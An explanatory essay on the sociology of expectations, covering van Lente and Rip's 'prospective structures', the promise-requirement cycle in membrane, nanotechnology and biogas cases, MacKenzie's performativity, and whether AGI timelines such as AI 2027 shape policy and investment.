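# Van Lente and Rip's "prospective structures" and performative expectations about AI

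## Expectations as prospective structures

A prospective structure is a shared expectation about a technology that guides and constrains what people do before the technology exists. Only their actions can fill it in. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of science and technology, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 book chapter. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts have since adopted this way of thinking, because a claim about what AI will become can influence investment and careers years before anyone can check it.

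The idea of prospective structures helps explain why engineers and ministries often talk as though a device that nobody has built were pressing on them, and spend accordingly. Because the device does not yet exist, the pressure comes from what people now say about it and from what others who have heard them are now doing. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this attention to the present as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. The researcher stops asking what will happen and asks how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty. This move gave rise to the sociology of expectations, which Van Lente's 2012 article, *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, defines as the study of how expectations arise and circulate informally in science and technology.

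In sociology, "structure" means the lasting patterns, such as laws, institutions and shared beliefs, that make some actions easy and others hard. "Agency" is the capacity of people and organisations to choose and act, and so to maintain or change those patterns. People usually enter a structure that already exists, as when a new lecturer joins a university with established posts and rules. A prospective structure is the outline of a field with roles for suppliers, funders and users, most of them still empty, and it lasts only if people fill them.

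### The texts

Van Lente and Rip developed the idea over most of a decade. They gave a joint paper, *Construction by expectation*, at a conference in Gothenburg in 1992, and van Lente finished his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, in 1993. He came to think that engineers start by imagining a world in which the technology exists, then work back to what they should be doing now. Students of innovation had tended to treat expectations as guesses that firms fall back on when they lack the information to calculate the best choice. In the thesis, van Lente followed expectations at three levels: one research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the promise of technology in general in Western culture, which he illustrated with the race for high-definition television. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements at each level.

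Van Lente and Rip published two works in 1998, so a citation to "van Lente and Rip 1998" can mean either. The phrase "prospective structures" is from "Expectations in Technological Developments", a chapter in van der Meulen and Disco's *Getting New Technologies Together*, a volume about coordination. The chapter's subtitle describes expectations as "an example of prospective structures" that agency has to fill in, which suggests that they are one member of a larger class. The other work, "The Rise of Membrane Technology", is an article in *Social Studies of Science* about a single field.

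In *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation in Technology Development and Technology Assessment* (2012), the German sociologist Schulz-Schaeffer quotes the chapter for the notion of a script and the article for that of mutual positioning. Van Lente returned to how promises become requirements in his sole-authored *Forceful Futures* (2000). Brown and Michael summarise his view of technological promise as a tacit contract, able to "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

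### From a statement to a shared agenda

An expectation statement is a public claim about what a technology will do or become, and on its face it is a description. According to the 1998 chapter, in a passage that Schulz-Schaeffer quotes, it also contains a "script" that marks out promising lines of research and development for the speaker or others to take up. The statement thereby attracts support of a specific kind.

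A 1991 story by Mark Weiser, which Schulz-Schaeffer reprints for another purpose, is a good example of a prospective structure. Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described the morning of a woman called Sal in a popular science magazine. Her alarm clock asks whether she wants coffee, her pen sends a newspaper quotation to her office, and a device in her car helps her find a parking spot. The story contains no instructions, but a display maker or a specialist in wireless networks could see work for themselves in it. The article came to count as the founding text of "ubiquitous computing", a field that later drew a lot of research money.

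The next premise is that people given a role in a public script are obliged to respond. Some evidence comes from van Merkerk's *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007), a doctoral thesis that Rip and van Lente helped to supervise. Van Merkerk ran workshops on lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory analysis onto a small chip, and studied how the participants assigned roles to one another. In one example, a participant assigned a role to someone in the room, who then had to declare a position. In another, the person was absent, and the others simply went on assigning roles. These examples don't show how often either outcome occurs, but they suggest that the premise is limited to people who can hear the script and have something to lose by keeping quiet. Others may decide the roles of those who are absent.

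People can respond to an expectation by following its script, refusing the role it gives them, or disputing the expectation itself. All three keep the expectation in circulation, since even those who refuse have to mention what they are refusing. But if every possible reaction counts as a response, the claim that people must respond is empty. It has content only if a public expectation changes the consequences of each option, so that people who stay out now need to justify it, when before they did not.

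In the last step, the responses interlock. Van Lente and Rip call this mutual positioning, in which "actors take up positions and make linkages", as Schulz-Schaeffer quotes from the membrane article. A ministry opens a funding programme because researchers appear ready. Researchers apply because there is a programme, and a company hires some of them because it does not want to be the only one without any. With each move the expectation becomes more specific, and people can derive requirements from it. The repeated sequence of promise, requirement and funded work is called the promise-requirement cycle. The result is an agenda, a shared list of problems, specifications and options that people in the field believe they must work on. Some of those involved may have wanted exactly this agenda, but it can form without anyone wanting it, as long as each of them adjusts to what the others seem about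 to do.

Schulz-Schaeffer accepts most of this but objects to reading expectations as only rhetoric that sets off a social chain reaction. If they were, he argues, nobody could tell whether to join in. A chemist needs some clue that chemistry will be useful, and can find it only in the content of the expectation. Schulz-Schaeffer takes the passage about scripts as a sign that van Lente and Rip agree. He has little doubt that visions affect which programmes get started and funded, but he is more sceptical that they steer engineers' daily choices, which is disputed. One German school of research found such steering in its historical case studies, but other studies did not confirm it. Schulz-Schaeffer suspects that the finding is a product of hindsight, because anyone who starts from a finished technology can always find an early vision that resembles it.

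### How binding is a shared agenda?

Such agendas, which people often call binding, are not binding in the plain sense of the word, since no court enforces an expectation. A laboratory can turn down its role in a roadmap, and a critic can announce that the technology will never work. The word is worth keeping only if refusal has bad consequences and one can say roughly when they become hard to bear.

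Van Merkerk uses the term "emerging irreversibilities" for patterns that make some actions easier and others harder. In the lab-on-a-chip field, for example, many people had come to agree that the promising use was testing patients where they receive care. A group that proposed such a test could join this trend and apply for funding. A group with another application in mind was free to pursue it, but had a harder time succeeding because fewer people recognized its promise, and it had to make a case that the first group could take for granted.

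The burden grows as other people arrange their work around the expectation. Van Merkerk's examples come from nanotechnology and chip manufacturing. Articles with "nanotube" in the title became more common over the 1990s, and in 1999 a specialised journal, the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research*, began to appear. Its publisher could in principle close it, but closing such a journal becomes harder as more researchers rely on it as an outlet and an audience. Industrial roadmaps are even harder to abandon, because companies build their own strategies on the predictability that a common roadmap gives them. A company that leaves one does so, van Merkerk writes, "with increasing costs and effort". An early refusal takes only an argument, but a company that refuses late may lose suppliers and customers who have prepared for something else.

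Refusing to go along with shared expectations is also harder for some actors than for others. Van Merkerk describes a position as a role that others accept, so actors cannot acquire one just by claiming it. Newcomers to a field need others to find their claims credible, and credibility comes partly from saying what those others already expect. Effective refusal therefore seems most likely among actors with an established position and their own money.

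All this is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the argument. A rising count of article titles shows that attention grew, but not that any researcher was worse off for working on something else. A run of good results with nanotubes would have produced the same rise. A proper test would compare groups that refused to follow the expectations with similar groups that followed them. Van Merkerk also notes that people can be wrong about how constrained they are. An attempt at something they thought they could not do may succeed and weaken the pattern, though a failed attempt would confirm it.

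Van Lente and Rip themselves supply a better image than binding. Van Merkerk reports that they define a "space", an opening for particular kinds of events and actions, partly as "a gradient for, and thus a constraint on, the range of actions". They wrote this about spaces, but it suits agendas just as well. People can go against an agenda, as they can walk uphill, and some do, but it gets harder as more of the others follow it.

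### Moore's law and some neighbouring ideas

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, first made such a forecast in 1965. Its history shows how a prospective structure differs from several things that resemble it.

Moore's law began as a prediction that later counts could confirm or refute, whether or not anyone acted on it. It became a prospective structure as people used it to guide their work. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains why the chip industry had reason to do this. Manufacturers had shifted long-range research onto equipment vendors, universities, consortia and governments, which depended on one another but could not fully see what the others were doing. Anyone designing a machine for chips that did not yet exist had to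 assume something about those chips, and Moore's law gave them a common target so that they could make the same assumptions.

The semiconductor industry set out this expectation in detailed documents. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, for example, set benchmarks for almost every aspect of manufacturing. But unlike an ordinary plan, the expectation had no owner with the authority to assign tasks to all the firms, agencies and universities concerned, or to call the whole effort off.

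To call a claim hype is to judge that it runs ahead of the evidence, whether or not anyone organises their work around it. Moore's law was a fairly sober extrapolation and chip makers planned by it, while many wild claims about technology have no such effect.

The likeness to a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because of how people react to it, causes the most confusion. Moore said he grew comfortable with the term "Moore's law" once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry" rather than merely recording its progress. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, takes this to mean that Moore thought his prediction had fulfilled itself. Mollick (2006) describes the supposed loop, in which firms turn predictions based on the law into production goals and, by meeting them, reinforce the law's standing as a measure of progress. He also thinks the more glowing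 accounts of the law do not fit its history well. Showing that the law fulfilled itself would require evidence that chips would have improved more slowly, or differently, if Moore had never shared his forecast. The loop alone is not such evidence, and Van Gerven asks whether the improvement was inevitable anyway.

Calling Moore's law a prospective structure means only that people oriented their work to the expectation, which would be true even if the doubling had stopped after five years. Sociologists would call the law performative because it changed the situation it described, whether or not it made itself true. Brown and Michael stress the difference between these two effects, remarking that "the past is littered with failed futures". Whether an expectation changes behaviour, whether it brings about what it describes, and whether it is true are separate questions. Moore's law plainly changed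 behaviour, but whether it caused the doubling is open to dispute. Its truth depends partly on which version one tests, since the quoted doubling time ranges from one year to two.

Moore's law is also an unusually easy case. Schulz-Schaeffer uses it as an example of incremental innovation, in which engineers extend a known trend and can therefore draw up detailed roadmaps. A radically new technology has no such trend, so the vision of what it will be and how people will use it stays vague. Those who take up a role in that vision have to work out what they expect while already spending money on it.

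## The promise-requirement cycle and two cases that test it

The promise-requirement cycle is van Lente's account of how people settle what a technology should be able to do while they are already paying for it. He drew it as a figure in his 1993 thesis. The innovation scholars Geels and Raven reproduced it in *Non-linearity and Expectations in Niche-Development Trajectories* (2006), a study of thirty years of ups and downs in Dutch biogas.

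The cycle begins with an opportunity, such as a surprising laboratory result or a shortage that a new device might relieve. Someone turns the opportunity into a promise by announcing what the technology could do. The promise goes further only if people with money or standing accept it. The technology then gets a place on a shared agenda, and discussion moves from whether to pursue it to what it must do. A filter, for instance, may have to pass a certain volume of water per hour, last five years and cost less than the equipment it replaces. People can divide the work of meeting these requirements, so that a university develops the material, a company makes the housing and a ministry pays. They work in a protected space, with money, time and tolerance for a technology that could not yet survive in the market. Eventually someone assesses the results against the requirements. Those who still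 believe in the technology respond with a new promise, which may be bolder, more modest or about something else, and the cycle starts again.

Borup and Konrad (2004) explain in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* that early promises are vague pictures of a possible world, while the requirements are more specific. They add that several rounds of the cycle may bring the promise and the actual work closer together, but don't always. They contrast the cycle with the purchase of a consumer product, where the gap between promise and delivery is usually small. A buyer can return a washing machine that doesn't work, but a ministry that funds a promising technology is paying partly to find out what the promise means in practice, so it finds it harder to tell whether it got what it paid for.

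Turning a promise into a requirement changes what counts as failure. If people only say that membranes could clean a factory's waste water, nobody is at fault when the membranes don't. Once a funder's programme requires it, a research group that cannot do it has fallen short. Van Lente found this conversion at "different, yet interconnected levels". In the AKZO project, expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and also protected the project. The levels might support each other. A project leader under pressure can appeal to the promise of the whole field, and people defending the field can appeal to a general faith in technology. If so, the field's promise can survive one failed project, but even a sound project may fail when the field loses credibility.

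### Membranes become a field

A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others. Reverse osmosis presses seawater through one to make drinking water, and dialysis uses one to clean the blood of kidney patients. These techniques have different customers and problems, and a specialist in one can work for years without needing the other. In their membrane article, Van Lente and Rip trace how such lines of work came to be presented as a single field called membrane technology.

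In his thesis, van Lente describes this as a social world forming around a technology that was still only a promise. The common name gave specialists in separate techniques something to promise together, though the name itself may not have brought in any money.

In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) call membrane technology an umbrella term, a label that gathers separate lines of work into one field with one promise. They compare the rise of such a term to a market in which scientists offer a package of research under an attractive name, and officials look for something useful to fund that they can connect with a public problem. A name that suits both sides catches on. It then appears in the titles of programmes and centres, and people start to argue over what belongs under it. Rip and Voß mention membranes as an early and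 "less grandiose" example, in which promises created a space that research and development gradually filled with working functions.

Until a technology works, it needs a promise champion, a person or body that speaks for it and whose reputation depends on it. A detached assessment is harder to get when the champion also leads much of the research meant to fulfil the promise. Champions also have reason to avoid a harsh assessment. Brown and Michael observe that failed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions, institutions and industries.

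The case also shows in detail how mutual positioning turns a general promise into an agenda. X-Flow made membranes from polymers, and Hoogovens Industrial Ceramics, an offshoot of a Dutch steelmaker, made them from ceramic. The oil company Shell also took a position. Ceramic withstands heat and harsh chemicals better, but polymer is usually cheaper. A firm that backs ceramic therefore has to explain why customers should pay more, and makers of polymer membranes learn from that explanation which weaknesses they need to work on. Through such moves, the three companies put the choice between polymer and ceramic on the field's agenda. A newcomer would then have to say which material it favoured, even if it preferred to discuss something else.

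A sceptic could reply, probably rightly, that the materials differ and that engineers would have had to compare them whatever the companies said. Positioning better explains why the comparison became a public issue among these particular companies than why anyone made it.

### Nanotechnology and the limits of protection

Rip and Voß follow a much larger umbrella term, nanotechnology, which covers research and engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The word was in use long before a field formed around it. Britain's National Initiative on Nanotechnology, which began in 1986, advertised the market potential of the research but failed to interest industry. The 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics went partly to the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms. People now list the prize as a milestone of nanotechnology, but the word appeared in neither the press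 release nor the laureates' speech.

In the United States, Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, brought government agencies together in 1997 to compare their scattered projects. A joint working group spent 1998 working on a common vision, and in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Scientists elsewhere began to use the word "nanotechnology" in their funding proposals, institutes renamed themselves, and governments compared budgets and argued that they must not fall behind. Rip and Voß call the announcement a "clinching event", at which the supply of research and the demand for it met. They concede that such an event is recognisable only afterwards.

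The acceptance of a promise is the step in the cycle that people most easily take for granted, and the British and American initiatives allow a rough comparison of it. Both had the same label and were promoted with talk of markets, but only the American one had the backing of a president and several ministries. The science had also advanced a good deal in the fourteen years between them, so the comparison is only some evidence that an attractive promise is not enough to win acceptance.

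Nanotechnology also shows that protection can bring demands later. At first funders asked few questions, and researchers could follow their interests. But the large innovations were slow to arrive, and venture capitalists began to pull out. By the late 2000s politicians wanted results from the funding. The Dutch consortium NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, could describe its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on possible risks. Meanwhile "green nanotechnology" appeared as a new promise, which Rip and Voß read as an attempt to win back the interest of investors and the public.

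Some of what people build in a protected space lasts after the excitement fades. Rip and Voß report that by 2010 publishers had launched 165 journals devoted to the field, 142 of which were still appearing, and they expect such investments to last. Coatings, dirt-repellent textiles and reinforced tennis racquets also reached the market. None of these amounts to the third industrial revolution that advocates had promised, but they are results that advocates can cite.

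### Biogas on Dutch farms

Biogas had no such protection. A farm biogas plant ferments manure in a closed tank, and the farmer burns the gas for heat or electricity. Geels and Raven begin their history in 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, when it was easy to promise an alternative to imported fuel. By the early 1980s farmers, builders and researchers had accepted the promise and put up plants on Dutch farms, much as one would expect from the cycle.

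The assessments were unfavorable because some plants produced much less gas than expected. Advocates responded with new promises, which gave people reasons to continue with a technology that had missed its original requirements. In 1986 the oil price fell, reducing the value of the fuel that biogas was supposed to replace. No plants were left by the end of 1995, but interest revived in 1999.

The yields were disappointing before the oil price fell, so the price was probably not the only reason plants closed. The two problems also compound each other. A plant that produces half the expected gas earns half the expected income from it, and if the price of fuel then halves too, it earns a quarter. A technology that had met its requirements might have survived the same fall in price, at least in a few places. We cannot tell from one country's history how many plants would have closed if only one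 of these problems had occurred.

Outside conditions can defeat a shared expectation, which seriously limits the promise-requirement cycle but does not quite refute it. Van Lente described how promises organise work, and his account is compatible with that work failing. But because the cycle fits success and failure equally well, it cannot be used to predict which will occur. Explaining the end of Dutch biogas also requires the price of oil and the biology of manure, neither of which is in the figure.

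The membrane companies and the farm biogas plants were both Dutch and date from roughly the same period, so a national tendency to believe technological promises cannot explain why one field grew and the other was abandoned. A likelier reason is that membranes had more uses. If they disappointed one industry, companies could still sell them to another, whereas farm biogas depended heavily on the price of one kind of product, energy. This is a guess from two cases that differ in many other ways.

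### Repair, disappointment and learning

When a new promise follows a bad result, it can be hard to tell whether people have learned something or are making excuses. A plant that produces too little gas may still be worth having for another reason. The next assessment can settle something only if the new promise brings a requirement that the technology could also fail to meet. Otherwise, no result in the protected space can count against the technology.

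The original cycle offers little help here because it largely leaves out learning. It includes an assessment step, but people can assess a project without changing their minds about anything important. Rip and Voß recount Konrad's research on the "information superhighway", a popular name in the early 1990s for the coming data networks. Government agencies and cities invested in projects under that banner. When projects failed, they blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects without reconsidering the promise. Judged by the figure alone, the cycle was still working well, even though they had not learned from the failures.

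People can learn different things from a disappointing project. Engineers may learn why a tank produces too little gas, users may learn that they want something else from it, and funders may learn that the promise was wrong. The engineers' lesson often gives people a reason to keep going, since a fault they understand looks like one they can fix. A field can get better at its work while nobody asks whether the work will ever do what its champions promised.

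Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which an expectation gains strength and then rather suddenly loses its power to coordinate people. It may grow again later, in nearly the same form or a changed one, and the cycle can repeat in the same field. The disappearance of the Dutch plants and the revival four years later fit that description, although the trouble had been building since the early 1980s.

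The evidence that hype cycles follow one standard shape is poor, although consultancies sell models of such a cycle to help clients decide when to invest. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examines internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which concerns materials that carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones. The patterns varied a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, which extends the thesis's claim about connected levels to decline. For biogas, this suggests but does not prove that a broader hope for renewable energy outlasted the hope for these particular plants and made the revival easier.

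### How often do promises come true?

Van Lente and Rip studied membrane technology after it had succeeded. Their history cannot show how often accepted promises lead to working technology, because it leaves out the promises that came to nothing. Adding biogas gives one success and one failure, which is no better a basis for an estimate. Estimating the rate would require a list of promises chosen without regard to how they turned out.

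Medicine has something close to that. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, reports that he and two colleagues identified 101 articles from 1979-83 in leading basic science journals that clearly promised a major use in treatment or prevention. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomised trial. Nineteen had at least one positive trial. Five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use.

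A later and larger count found a similar result. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* (2024) covers 281 therapies for which at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. Half had reached a study in humans and 40% a randomised trial, but only 5% had been approved. The approval rate was 20% for cancer and 1% for circulatory diseases, though the cancer figure is based on just 15 therapies.

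By these counts, many promises changed what people did, since a trial takes money, staff and patients, but far fewer came true. Case studies of successes tend to obscure this difference. Among Ioannidis's 101 articles, those with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to tests in humans. This would be expected if promises advance when organisations with resources take up a role in them, but also if companies are good at picking the better ideas.

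Drug development is an odd comparison for membranes or biogas because it has strict regulators and depends on animals that differ from people. Another difference, which may matter more, is that each therapy is one attempt, while an umbrella term covers many. Suppose a field contains twenty independent lines of work, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is only an illustration, since real lines of work are not independent and the 5% comes from medicine. But it shows how a field can do well under its common name even though most of the promises people made for it failed.

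## Performativity and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Unlike the promises made for membranes or biogas, a timeline gives a date, and people who hear it can change when AI reaches that level. Investors may speed up progress by funding more research, and governments may slow it by restricting research. Anyone judging a timeline therefore has to consider how people reacted to it as well as whether it was right.

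### Degrees of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting it. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married. The sociologist Michel Callon later applied the word to economics. MacKenzie (2006) explains in *Is Economics Performative?* that calling economics performative means arguing that "it does things" as well as describing an economy outside it.

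Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, distinguished several degrees of performativity, and Mäki (2013) quotes his definitions in *Performativity*. In "generic" performativity, people such as traders or regulators use a piece of economics. In "effective" performativity, that use affects the economy. In "Barnesian" performativity, a narrower kind that MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the economy match the theory more closely. In counterperformativity, using the theory makes the economy match it less closely.

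MacKenzie's main case is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. On the day in April 1973 when the first exchange devoted to options opened in Chicago, one trader found prices 30 to 40% above the model's. Traders began to subscribe to sheets of prices calculated from the model, with instructions for spotting options that were cheap or expensive relative to each other. They bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones, which narrowed discrepancies that would have counted against the model. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford think this helped the model pass its early tests, but they cannot say how much of the general fall in prices it explains, because the new exchange also brought more competition.

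Use of the same model probably helped to make it less accurate in 1987. Many large investors were following a strategy derived from it that required them to sell more as prices fell. On 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%, its worst day ever, and the price of the contracts that these investors mostly traded fell by 29%. Under the model's assumptions, such a fall was close to impossible. MacKenzie and Bamford call the crash counterperformative to the extent that the investors' selling deepened it, but they admit that this extent is uncertain. Option prices have not fitted the model well since.

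Mäki objects to calling theories "performative" because saying "I promise" is itself the promise, whereas a theory changes a market only if people learn it, believe it and act on it, which is ordinary cause and effect. MacKenzie and Bamford agree with him about the causes but still use the word. The distinction applies to AI timelines because nobody can create AGI by announcing it. Anyone who calls a timeline performative therefore needs to explain who acted differently after hearing it, and how.

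Critics have also complained that the word "performativity" covers too much. Markets consist of human actions, so people trivially "perform" them, and Healy (2006) warns in *MacKenzie's Engine* that this makes the thesis too easy to satisfy. The blog post *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), on Organizations and Markets, complains more sharply that sociologists rescue the thesis from failed predictions by relabelling them as counterperformative. This would be fair if sociologists supplied only the label, but in the case of the crash, MacKenzie and Bamford also identify who was selling and why the model required them to sell.

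### An invented example

Suppose that AI would reach some level of ability in 2040 if nobody published a forecast. Someone then publishes the forecast year F, and people react with strength k. The arrival year A is

A = 2040 − k(2040 − F)

The bracketed term is the gap in years between the forecast and 2040, and k is the share of that gap that the reaction closes. For a forecast of 2030, the gap is ten years.

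| Reaction (k) | Arrival year (A) | The forecast of 2030 was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2040 | ignored and wrong |
| 0.5 | 2035 | influential but wrong |
| 1 | 2030 | self-fulfilling |
| −0.5 | 2045 | self-defeating |

With k at 0.5, the forecast is still five years off, but it is performative in MacKenzie's Barnesian sense because the reaction halves its original ten-year error. In general, a forecast of year F is off by (1 − k)(2040 − F) years, which is zero only if F is 2040 or k is 1. If k were 1 for every forecast, any published date would come true. MacKenzie dismisses as a "crude claim" the equivalent idea about options, that any formula would have worked if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it.

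In practice, nobody knows that AI would otherwise have arrived in 2040. If it arrives in 2030 as forecast, an observer cannot tell whether the forecast brought it forward, as with Moore's law. The reaction to a real forecast would also be hard to reduce to a single number, because an alarming date could attract investment one year and restrictions the next.

### The case against the dates

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves cites van Lente's thesis and the 2013 comparison of hype cycles, but he draws on the wider sociology of expectations and bases his argument on hype and fiction rather than prospective structures. He argues that ordinary hype gathers around a product and fades when the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation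 at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can check such a claim in the present, so attention and money keep coming. He thinks AGI's promoters benefit from describing it as both near and far away, because investors must hurry if it is near and nobody has to answer for its absence if it is decades off.

Belsunces Gonçalves adds that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies, but his examples don't establish this. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which means roughly the early 2030s, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These four people were predicting different milestones with different degrees of confidence. Evidence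 that timelines keep receding would have to show one person repeatedly postponing the same milestone as its date approached, and the date in Legg's prediction, the oldest of the four, has not yet passed. Connecting the dates with funding would also require checking whether each person's revisions came before or after funding rounds, which Belsunces Gonçalves, who calls his paper theoretical, does not attempt.

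The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, is less concerned with when AGI will supposedly arrive than with how talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability". A government that believes some company will build AGI regardless may feel that its only choice is whether to help its own firms build it first. The institute thinks this excuses governments from dealing with the effects of the AI already in use. The sense of inevitability also lets people invoke AGI to override concerns in other debates. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate effects of data centres, arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the data centres have to come first. The institute remarks that advocates of AGI, unlike those of earlier technical fixes, don't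 have to show how it would work.

However, a person who says AGI will arrive soon isn't necessarily saying it is inevitable. They may believe that AGI will arrive within two years unless governments stop it, and want governments to do so. The institute answers that warnings about AI destroying humanity often have the same effect as the sales pitch, because they also depict AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

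### AI 2027, a warning that may work as a promise

The best-known of these warnings, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they become superhuman during 2027. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author, had left OpenAI in 2024. He and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

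AI 2027 said that its scenario was not a recommendation and that "our goal is predictive accuracy", though the forecasters also hoped to start a conversation about steering towards a good outcome. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, while their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when a forecaster thinks that AGI might arrive very late but cannot arrive very early. Readers who saw only the title could easily miss this difference.

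Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, called the AI 2027 scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In his view, such documents are practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic because they help these companies persuade investors that AGI is imminent. After Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy.

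The postponement did not last. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

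In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The biggest influence on them was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

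Marcus's headline is out of date, though the new 2027 date is still only a forecast. The revisions are better evidence about the group's motives. The group moved its dates later after Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, which a marketer would be unlikely to do, and then moved them earlier for reasons that outsiders can examine. It has also graded its own predictions in public, which deep hype should make nearly impossible. The group graded itself, and progress on measurable quantities is not the same as AGI, but the 65% score shows that the predictions can be checked.

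Marcus's charge doesn't depend on motive, however. A warning can serve as a promise whatever its writers intend, because both contain the same expectation statement, that AI will soon be extremely powerful. That statement's script has a role for an official who wants to restrict the technology and another for an investor who wants to own some of it, and the warning's writers can't decide which role readers take up.

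MacKenzie and Bamford describe a case in which people did control the reaction to a model. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of American options, adopted a family of models in which extreme price movements are common. It used them to help set the deposits that traders must make as a safeguard, so that the disasters in the models would become less likely. MacKenzie and Bamford call this "deliberate counterperformativity". AI 2027 could work similarly if governments reacted to it with restraint, and in November Lifland and colleagues did call for a pause or a substantial slowing of development. But forecasters can't make their readers choose restraint over a race the way the clearing corporation can make its members provide deposits.

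A pause would not prove the November forecast wrong, because Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens without a deliberate slowdown. Their forecast corresponds to the 2040 in the invented example, not to A. This is the right way to state a warning, but it means the forecast can be cleanly tested only if people ignore the advice that comes with it.

### Do timelines change what people do?

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that AI timelines influence what people do. AI 2027 clearly reached the White House. Marcus reports that Vance mentioned it and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser there, was angry when the dates slipped. This shows that officials used the scenario, which is the lowest of MacKenzie's degrees of performativity. It may show a little more, since an adviser who had ignored the scenario would have had no reason to feel misled. Marcus makes the much stronger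 claim that national policy rested on the idea. He notes that the scenario's talking points resembled Washington's, but officials who worried about China or wanted economic growth might have pursued the same policy without AI 2027.

The AI Now Institute describes an older case, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to produce general advances in AI. The institute calls it a universally acknowledged failure that did not achieve even its own goals. In the terms of the example, the expectation attracted a lot of money, but k stayed near zero. The expectation's effect is hard to isolate even here, because the administration also wanted new weapons and feared Japanese competition. The initiative also concerned a general promise of better AI, so it can't show whether a particular date makes a difference.

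A direct test would vary only the predicted date of AGI. Researchers could give comparable groups of officials or investors the same report on AI, with AGI expected in 2028 in one version and 2045 in the other, and ask each group to divide up a budget. Because this would measure only what people say they would do, researchers could also compare the actions of agencies whose staff had studied AI 2027 with those of similar agencies whose staff had not, before and after its publication in April 2025. Neither Marcus nor Belsunces Gonçalves offers a comparison of this kind. MacKenzie had interviews with traders, the instructions that came with the price sheets, and price records, and he still could not separate the model's effect from that of the new exchange. The claim that AI timelines steer policy is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it.

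### Influence and truth

Even good evidence that a timeline changed behaviour would not show that the timeline was unfounded. A hurricane warning empties a town and earns money for plywood sellers, and the hurricane may still come. Mäki makes this point about MacKenzie's own definitions. If using a theory can make the world more like the theory, then a "performed" theory can be true, so its being performative does not show that it is false.

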